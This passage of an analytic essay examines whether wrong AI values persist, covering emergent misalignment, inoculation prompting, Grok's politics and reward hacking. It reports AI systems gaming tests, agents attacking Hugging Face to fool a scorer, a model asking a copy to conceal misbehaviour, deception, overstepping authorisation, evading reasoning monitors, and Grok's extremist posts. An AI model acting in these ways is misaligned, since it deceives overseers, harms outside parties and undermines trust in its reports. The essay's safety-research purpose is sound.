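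Early stopping also failed with the medical advice. The models became misaligned after learning on average 39% of the task, and no run learned 90% of it without becoming misaligned. Reckless advice to patients is already close to indifference about human welfare, so the models had to generalize less to become misaligned. Stopping early might therefore not help a developer when the task itself is cruel, even if it works when the task is merely sloppy.

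The models got worse the longer the same lesson continued, so these results don't suggest that wrong values wear off. Stopping early works because it cuts the lesson short.

### Telling the model to be evil

Tan and colleagues found another way to limit how far a bad habit spreads, which they call *inoculation prompting*. Before fine-tuning a model on bad examples, they added a sentence to each one telling the model to behave badly. When they removed the sentence after training, the model behaved much better than one trained on the same examples without it.

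They first demonstrated this with harmless habits, by training GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits and carry them over to other subjects. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

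For emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment that came from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow habits. For insecure code, telling the model more specifically that its code often had a subtle error also worked. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors had no such benefit, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

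Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which leaves less to learn. The training formula shows why this could work. If the model gives a token in the training example probability *p*, training reduces −log *p*, and the push on that token's score is 1 − *p*. If an ordinary assistant gives a malicious token a probability of 0.01 and one told to be evil gives it 0.9, the instruction cuts the push from 0.99 to 0.1. Since the instruction already makes the token likely, training should do much less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

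This may also explain why the educational context helped in Betley's experiment, since it too gave an innocent reason for the insecure code. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues trained a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it went back to telling the truth once the instructions were gone.

The protection is incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though it refers only to insecure code and they hadn't used it in training. They say they can't fully explain this.

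### Can later training undo it?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small amount of good data can reverse the misalignment, even when the data is unrelated to the original fault. This is the best evidence so far that further training can remove wrong values. It also fits the persona account, because a few good answers of any kind could be enough to shift the model out of the bad persona.

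The reversal may be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: mixing good examples in with the bad ones, retraining on helpful and harmless conversations afterwards, and inoculation prompting. After any of these, a model could pass the standard tests and still be misaligned in particular contexts. When one of those contexts triggered the misalignment, the model misbehaved as broadly as one trained without any remedy.

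The toy model shows how this can happen. Adding good examples on other subjects forces *a* down to 0, and the model can then fit all the examples by setting *b* to 2. It then behaves well except on questions about money. A real model might behave badly only when the conversation has some feature that no tester thought to vary, and *Conditional misalignment* warns that the triggers can be hard to predict.

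A different line of work suggests that *all* fine-tuning is fairly shallow. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are "elastic", and tend to return to what pretraining taught them. Their theory treats each body of training data as a spring whose stiffness is its size. If a model has learned from datasets of sizes *D*₁ and *D*₂, a small amount of further training on something else worsens its fit to them by amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂, with

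*D*₁ · Δ₁ ≈ *D*₂ · Δ₂.

If there was a thousand times as much pretraining text as fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data should worsen a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues tested this by saving copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning, then training later copies to imitate earlier ones and earlier copies to imitate later ones. Training error was lower in every comparison when later copies imitated earlier ones, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 compared with 0.1721). The errors may also differ because the earlier copies write more predictable text, which would be easier for any copy to imitate.

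In the other test, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, followed by up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started better but deteriorated faster, then levelled off. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains this by saying that deeper alignment takes the model further from its pretrained state, which strengthens the pull back towards that state. The initial drop was also faster in larger models, but the largest in that comparison had only 7 billion weights.

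Schreiber and Goldstein similarly found that the better aligned a model was to begin with, the more its alignment deteriorated after training on insecure code. But initial alignment didn't predict the difference between the effects of training on insecure and secure code, so any fine-tuning may simply reduce alignment more in models that start with more of it.

Elasticity, a model's tendency to return to its pretrained state, should weaken bad lessons as well as good ones. A few thousand examples of insecure code are a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining, which may be why a little good data can undo so much of the damage. But the pretrained model may also behave badly. Tice and colleagues found that ordinary web text can teach a model to make bad choices, and elasticity would make values learned that way harder to change than values learned in later training.

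In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), Jaipersaud and Creager also cite evidence that some models act to keep earlier or assigned goals when pressured to change them.

### Values that arrive together

Emergent misalignment suggests that a language model's values are at least partly linked, contrary to Bensinger's view that values don't tend to come together. Language models learn from human writing about kind and cruel characters, in which a character's honesty usually goes with patience and concern for others. Training that strengthens one of these traits tends to strengthen some of the others.

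This spread helps developers with good intentions, because nobody could write an example for every situation a model will meet. When Arora and colleagues taught honesty, refusals of harmful requests also increased. The stories Tice and colleagues wrote about AI behaving well also improved behaviour in situations the stories didn't cover.

The traits don't always change together, however. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight types of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.2, most often deception. Schreiber and Goldstein found that only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. A developer who sees one trait improve can't assume that the others have improved too, as creativity's effect on refusals shows.

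The same tendency makes a careless lesson more dangerous. A system that learned each habit separately would have written bad code but still given decent answers about boredom and marriage. GPT-4o did worse because it had a richer concept of the kind of assistant that betrays its users. In these models, connections between concepts helped one bad habit spread to the rest of their behaviour, whereas Loosemore had hoped such connections would protect a machine from a single bad instruction.

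## xAI's attempts to change Grok's views

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a language model that people can talk to privately or tag in a post on X, Musk's social network. Musk says Grok is committed to political neutrality. He has also complained since its launch in 2023 that its answers are too "woke", and xAI has changed it many times in response. Grok is a good test of whether capable models' views are hard to change, because Musk has been publicly determined to change Grok's for years.

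Whether the lessons were wrong depends on one's politics. Musk thinks Grok learned a bias from the internet and that he is removing it, while his critics think he is adding one. We can ask how easily an owner can change a model's answers, and how long the old answers last, without settling that dispute.

### Three ways to change an answer

xAI can retrain Grok, which changes its weights. It can leave the weights alone and rewrite the system prompt, as developers call the written instructions placed ahead of every conversation. Or it can change what Grok reads before answering, such as the posts and websites that a search brings up.

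Retraining can shift a model's politics. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found that most chatbots leaned left, and he cites studies in which fairly cheap fine-tuning on slanted text moved a model to the left, the centre or the right. But the three kinds of change can look identical to a user. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that developers disclose only part of what they do, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced an answer.

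### May to July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The company promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing its system prompts. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that these included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical".

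In June, a user on X objected when Grok said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another new instruction, quoted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Fortune, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made hostile generalisations about people with Jewish surnames.

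xAI apologised that week. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes its explanation that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions, and it ran for 16 hours. One of them, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI said the update also made Grok echo existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

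That explanation probably doesn't cover everything. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the previous weekend, apparently before the update, in which Grok agreed that a particular group puts subversive themes into Hollywood films and named Jewish executives. Before the weekend's new instructions, Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood. The published instructions may have been enough to produce the later answer, but Grok's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so nobody can trace a particular reply to one line of the instructions with confidence.

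It may seem odd that a few sentences could have such an effect without any retraining. But to a language model, an instruction is partly a clue about what sort of speaker comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of Grok continuing in an extremist's voice are normally 1 to 10,000. An instruction to offend people makes that voice 50 times likelier, and a thread full of extremist posts makes it 100 times likelier. With only the instruction, about 0.5% of replies would be extremist, and with only the thread, about 1%. If the two clues are independent, together they raise the odds to

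50 × 100 to 10,000 = 1 to 2,

so one reply in three is extremist. Remove both clues and the odds return to 1 to 10,000. The extremist voice was in the weights all along, as the work on harmful personas would suggest.

### Replaying the old instructions

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how New York Times reporters tested the effect of xAI's instructions. They took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the connection programmers use. They placed xAI's system prompts from different dates ahead of the questions. This should isolate the effect of the instructions fairly well, since the reporters compared old prompts rather than old models.

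By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). An instruction to distrust the media and speak bluntly doesn't specify a political direction. It may have brought out views that Grok would otherwise have hedged, including some on the left.

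When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May instructions said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the July instructions, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. This doesn't strictly contradict its June remark that right-wing violence was more deadly, because incidents and deaths are different measures. An instruction can change a political answer a good deal by changing which measure the model uses, without changing any fact it has learned.

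On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. When it named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's, as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts.

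The newspaper also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses, which runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So in mid-2025 xAI had changed what Grok said on X, but this test found no sign that it had given the model itself very different politics.

Other tests from that period gave conflicting results about Grok's politics. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by a company that sells tools for testing AI, put Grok 4 to the right of most rivals but still left of centre. It also found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than any other model was. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. A co-author reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that they judged Grok the most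 left-wing. The two tests used different questions and different judges, so Grok's rank depended heavily on the method. In November 2025, PJ Media, a conservative outlet, complained that Grok recommended Democrats when shown sample ballots. Its evidence was screenshots and a few trials, but the complaint shows that the July changes hadn't satisfied the people they were meant to please.

### The models of 2026

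In early 2026, Musk called a new version, Grok 4.20, "BASED" because it answered no when asked whether America is on stolen land. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News, in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, that every other major model had been "lobotomized by the woke mind virus". Dagens' *Elon Musk boasts Grok denies US was built on stolen land* reports that when someone asked Grok about the subject separately, it said that the country was largely built on land once controlled by Indigenous peoples, and that many historians describe the acquisition of much of that land as theft or coercion.

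Timoneda's comparison of two releases is more informative than screenshots. He wrote scripts in which a user reveals a political identity over seven turns, asks "So should abortion be legal?" and then presses twice for a direct answer. He ran each script 50 times on Grok 3 in February and on Grok 4.3 in July. A language model scored the answers that took a position, from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal).

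| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers only) | 0.83 |

Grok 3 told both sides what they wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 stopped doing so for liberals but still leaned towards conservatives, though its answers to moderate conservatives were actually *less* restrictive than before. An average would hide most of this, because both versions usually refused to take a side. If a model refuses 85% of the time and each refusal counts as a neutral 5, answers averaging 3 only bring the overall score down to

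0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 3 = 4.7.

Timoneda got 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3 when he scored refusals that way.

These are different releases, so the change could well be in the weights. It could also be a side effect of training meant for something else, and Timoneda says outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it.

In June, Schaul (2026) tested six models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 33% (the latter figure is from The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*). No other model gave as many right-leaning answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. On trans rights, Grok took an exclusively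 right-leaning position that matches Musk's. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* interprets this as a sign of deliberate intervention on particular subjects.

By October, Grok 4.7 appeared to have moved much further. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. OpenAI objected that the test used the API and forced models to choose, whereas the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to. Grok's consumer version also declined, though Parikh said simple prompts could get both to name a candidate.

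However, Grok's preference seems to have come largely from what it read. It cited posts on X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. When Parikh repeated 30 races without internet search, Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT, without search, still picked Democrats in 24 of 30. (Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so even the version without search may have been following instructions.)

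### Was Grok resisting?

For more than two years, Grok's answers kept returning to mainstream sources and contradicting its owner, even though he could change anything about it. This could suggest that its views were hard to change. But a few lines of instruction had it praising Hitler within days, which could suggest that they were easy to change.

The second reading is right about instructions, since whatever general intelligence Grok had in July 2025 didn't stop it from following bad ones, and people had to remove them. But we can learn little from the episode about whether the model had acquired a bad *value*. A year later, Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism as strongly as Timoneda's scale allowed, even when users sympathised with Nazism and pressed the model twice.

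Grok's older views also persisted, but intelligence may not be the reason. Evidence could make an intelligent learner hold on to a fact, but not to a view about the death penalty or taxes. On such questions, the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall told the Post, people have to add their own values to the facts. Yet models from rival companies lean the same way on many of these questions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

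A more likely cause is the training text that the models share. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. Musk gave a similar explanation in February 2025, when he wrote that the "woke mind virus" is tough to remove even from Grok "because there is so much woke content on the internet", as Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports. The social network Gab had the same trouble with Arya, a chatbot it says it built on Christian and conservative principles. In the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, and exceptional intelligence is an unlikely explanation for that.

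If the training text is responsible, a model that had read mostly conservative text would probably have been just as hard for a liberal owner to change. Musk's complaint is then evidence that wrong values can last, because by his standards pretraining accidentally gave Grok bad values that years of effort by a rich company have only partly removed. By his critics' standards, Grok began with better values and its owner has been weakening them, with more success in later and more capable versions. Neither account gives intelligence much of a role in protecting the model from wrong values.

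Climate change is a fairer test of whether evidence protects a model, because it is largely a factual question. Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user. It averaged 6.78 with strongly sceptical users, and roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics agreed with them outright. Its answers moved back towards the consensus by 0.85 points each time the user pressed, though the user offered no new evidence. So Grok seems to have learned the consensus view but softened it for sceptics. Four of the other five systems gave sceptics and believers almost the same answer.

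### Political subjects in Chinese models

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or reframe certain political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Unlike xAI's system prompts, this training changes the models' weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested whether it also removes knowledge of these subjects from the models.

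Researchers chose 90 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3 tended to answer falsely. They compiled over 1,500 relevant facts from an American model's answers and had a second American model check them. Qwen3 sometimes gave the correct facts unprompted, so it had evidently learned them. Three methods were the most reliable at getting it to state more of these facts. One was to drop the usual chat format and have the model continue a document, for example one that quotes a censored AI and then introduces an "Unbiased AI". The others were to show the model 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, and to fine-tune it on honesty in general, without mentioning the banned subjects. No method removed every false answer.

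Qwen3 could also judge which of its own answers were false nearly as well as an uncensored model could. Models that researchers had taught false facts, by contrast, mostly defended those facts as true. Qwen3's training changed what it tended to say but left much of its knowledge intact, so the lesson was more like a value than a belief.

Qwen3 withheld knowledge it had, and letting it reason before answering made no significant difference to its honesty. This is evidence against the idea that a learner given time to think will drop a bad lesson. The strongest methods for drawing out withheld knowledge also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, so those models were also withholding knowledge.

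The restrictions did weaken in one case. DeepSeek made a smaller model by training Meta's Llama to imitate R1, and Casademunt and colleagues found that it told falsehoods on these subjects much less often than R1 did. They suspect this is because Llama had never been censored.

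## Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

Researchers have recorded reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a test without doing the intended task, since at least 2016. That is enough history to ask whether a known problem with teaching values gets solved as systems improve.

Rohin Shah told AI Impacts in 2019 that he expected researchers to correct faults as AI gradually developed. He thought systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in catastrophic ones, and that researchers would learn from the small failures. He knew other people would reject that last step because they thought developers would fix a problem only superficially, release the system again and hope for the best. Shah's counterexample was fairness, which attracted a great deal of research once someone noticed that AI systems weren't very fair. Asya Bergal, one of his interviewers, suggested that researchers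 might miss a fault and then build a bigger system that hid it. Shah thought it would be strange if a system deliberately hid information and nobody noticed or investigated.

His forecast was about human extinction, so ten years of AI systems cheating on tests can't refute it. But his reasoning that people will notice a fault, find its cause and make a repair that holds should apply to smaller faults too. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a discussion from late 2021, he also made the more modest claim that many approaches don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it leads to extinction. Developers would have to keep replacing repairs of that kind as their systems improved.

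### From a boat race to coding tests

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, hitting other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

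The agent had no concept of a race. It had learned which movements raised a number, and nothing in its training indicated that the number stood for anything. If all reward hacking were like this, a system with common sense might well stop doing it.

By 2020 Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 cases of what they called specification gaming. In one, a program playing Tetris paused the game just before it would have lost. In another, people trained a simulated robot hand by judging videos of it, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Lists like this show how varied the fault is, but not whether it is becoming rarer, because nobody counted the systems that behaved well.

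*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that measured reward hacking in four domains. The study found that stronger optimisation can raise the score while worsening performance on the intended task. So by 2022 there was some evidence that better learners would make reward hacking worse.

Language models do know what a race is, but by 2025 developers were rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and some coding models altered the tests or wrote code that worked only on the cases tested. Late that year, an American government centre found agents searching the internet for answers to Cybench, a test of hacking skill, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026). A later study found that 16 of 464 successful attempts on Cybench (3.4%) had relied on published solutions or on overwriting the tests.

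Flawed tests are partly to blame for reward hacking. Researchers at Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, by forcing every test to report a pass. They built it to show that the benchmark could be fooled, so their result doesn't measure how often a model would try to fool it.

### Eleven hours or 270

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The estimate depended on what METR did with the attempts in which the model cheated:

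| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A small invented example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails the other two. Its success rate is then

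- 4/10 = 40% if cheating counts as failure;
- 4/6 ≈ 67% if the cheating attempts are thrown away;
- 8/10 = 80% if cheating counts as success.

The model's horizon is therefore below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure, and above 16 hours otherwise. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is also far longer than any task METR tested. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

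In the examples METR described, the model tried to get a task's hidden tests or the expected answer. METR caught this model cheating more often than it caught any other public model tested in the same setup, but it cautions that a task's wording can affect the rate.

OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such faults were easy to see and that OpenAI had reported them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. Shah's expectation that people would notice deception early has held up well so far, though this doesn't show that they can get rid of it.

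### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, another test of hacking skill, with some of its usual safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

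The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours. But they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they looked for a way to make it appear that they had. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't set up that check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

So hundreds of agents attacked an outside company partly because of a check that didn't exist. They had correctly worked out what the test's designers wanted, but they treated it as an obstacle. The boat in the lagoon had no concept of what its designers wanted, so it couldn't have made that mistake.

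The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, because the test's developers had mistakenly included some software flaws that no one could exploit. This counts in the agents' favour, since honest work could earn them nothing, but the honest response was to report that the task was impossible. Many agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their assignment, and joined in anyway.

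It is also uncertain whether each agent simply wanted a high score. Some risked failing their own task by joining experiments to gain information for the others. Wijk and colleagues' account of the agents' motives is provisional, because they had to rely on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Security controls also don't change the motive behind these incidents.

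### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more behaviour that OpenAI called deceptive than its predecessor did. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

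Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved in one respect, as it was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. This is a plausible source of trouble, because a model rewarded in training for getting past a broken tool or a missing file may also learn to get past a missing permission, unless something in the training distinguishes the two.

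Deception and exceeding one's authority are not always reward hacking, and OpenAI said it had not yet found the cause of the regression. But a newer and more capable model had become worse at something OpenAI was trying hard to improve. OpenAI did notice this before release and held the model back, as Shah thought developers would.

### Signs of progress

Several results from the same months suggest that developers are making progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the version released in September, before the one OpenAI shelved. OpenAI tested whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about coding work, and declines to use a planted shortcut on difficult ExploitGym problems. It reports that Astra was better than earlier models at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding tool, Codex,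 Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

This is encouraging because the simulation used ordinary work, and a halving between models released a few months apart is fast. But OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, as a limit on what these results show.

In December the safety company Gray Swan (2026) published a comparison that included reward hacking. The lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes Gray Swan's test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up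 space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan also does private testing for AI companies, though it says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full control of the findings. If its figures are right, some of the most capable models have the lowest rates of reward hacking, so high capability doesn't inevitably bring high rates of it.

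Developers may also be able to automate some of the repairs. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the model failures they were assigned. This is the most direct support for the engineering version of the short-life claim, because it suggests that the supply of people who can fix faults need not limit how many get fixed. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that any AI better than people at alignment research would already be dangerous because of the power of the work. The study suggests that less powerful systems can do some useful repairs, but it doesn't settle their disagreement, because fixing ten known faults is much less ambitious than outperforming people at alignment research.

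However, mitigating a fault can mean only making it rarer, and someone had to identify each of the ten faults before the automated researchers could start. The researchers also needed a measure of success, which they could have learned to game. In Anthropic's earlier experiment on learning from weak teachers, copies of Claude sometimes cheated on their measure.

Companies have started to publish more about the faults they find. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Without experiments on the training data, though, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a fix removed the cause of a fault or only its symptoms. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search the data for similar incidents, and to remove parts of it and see whether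 the behaviour changes.

### Old tests and harder tasks

Agents look much worse on the September benchmark, CheatBench. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it to give agents difficult assignments with an accessible way to cheat. For example, an agent might have to work out where a photograph was taken when a file on the same computer contains the correct coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but merely noticing it doesn't. The instructions make it clear that the agent should work honestly, but they usually don't explicitly forbid cheating.

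| Model | CheatBench, all ten categories | CheatBench, software | CheatBench, mathematics | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 62% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 90% | 9.5% or less |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 95% | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 98% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 98% | 50.9% |

GPT-6 Astra cheated at least five times as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test. The two tests give fairly similar results for which companies' models cheat least, but a model has no single rate of reward hacking, because how often it cheats depends on how hard the work is and how easy it is to find a way round it.

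The columns for software and mathematics suggest that fixes may not carry over to new tasks. The worst publicity about reward hacking began with software, and developers have had the most practice at preventing it there. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix to a software problem, but it cheated in every attempt in four other categories, including creative writing and professional office work. In the mathematics category, where agents had to prove open conjectures, even Opus 5.5 usually tried to open a planted proof. The categories differ in design as well as subject, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the results are what one would expect if developers had fixed the familiar form of reward hacking without removing the general tendency to cheat.

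Rates on a fixed test can also fall for a reason that has nothing to do with values. Suppose honest work on a task succeeds with probability *p*, and cheating gets the same reward with probability *q*. Training that counts only the reward will favour cheating whenever

*q* > *p*.

If *q*, the chance that cheating fools the scorer, is 0.6, a model whose chance *p* of doing the task honestly is 0.3 does better by cheating. A later model with a *p* of 0.95 does better by being honest, so it passes the old test without cheating. If the later model is then given a task on which its *p* is again 0.3, it does better by cheating again. On the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, *p* was zero, so cheating was the better choice if it had any chance of fooling the scorer.

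Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Phan and colleagues compared current agents with earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on matched tasks. The earlier models cheated less, even when they had found an opportunity. If only difficulty mattered, they should have cheated more, since they were presumably worse at doing the tasks honestly. Something about the newer models, perhaps the much heavier use of rewards in their training, has made them more likely to take a shortcut when they find one. This comparison is the best evidence against the short-life claim, because it holds the tasks fixed and the newer models still cheated more.

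Falling rates could also mean that the cheating has become harder to see. If a model cheats on 20% of tasks and its monitors catch 90% of cases, the measured rate is 18%. If the next model cheats just as often but the monitors catch only 45% of cases, the measured rate is 9%, and the problem seems to have halved. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that for this reason it could become *more* worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults. It approved of OpenAI's policy of not training against a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, because punishing what it writes there could teach it to hide its intentions.

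There is some reason for this concern. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's account of the models it released after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the 0.8% rate on Gray Swan's test, also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI seems to have repaired much of the regression within a couple of months, but the new models' reports are slightly less honest, which makes the repair harder to confirm.

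CheatBench provides a little evidence on the other side. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the others. But an agent that keeps its suspicions to itself might still behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

### Why it has lasted

Reward hacking could persist because the measures used in training are imperfect. Software tests miss things, and so do human raters, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. A more general model could help by acting as a better examiner or by finding the gaps in a test before training starts. But the model being trained improves too, and it could learn to game each new measure. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

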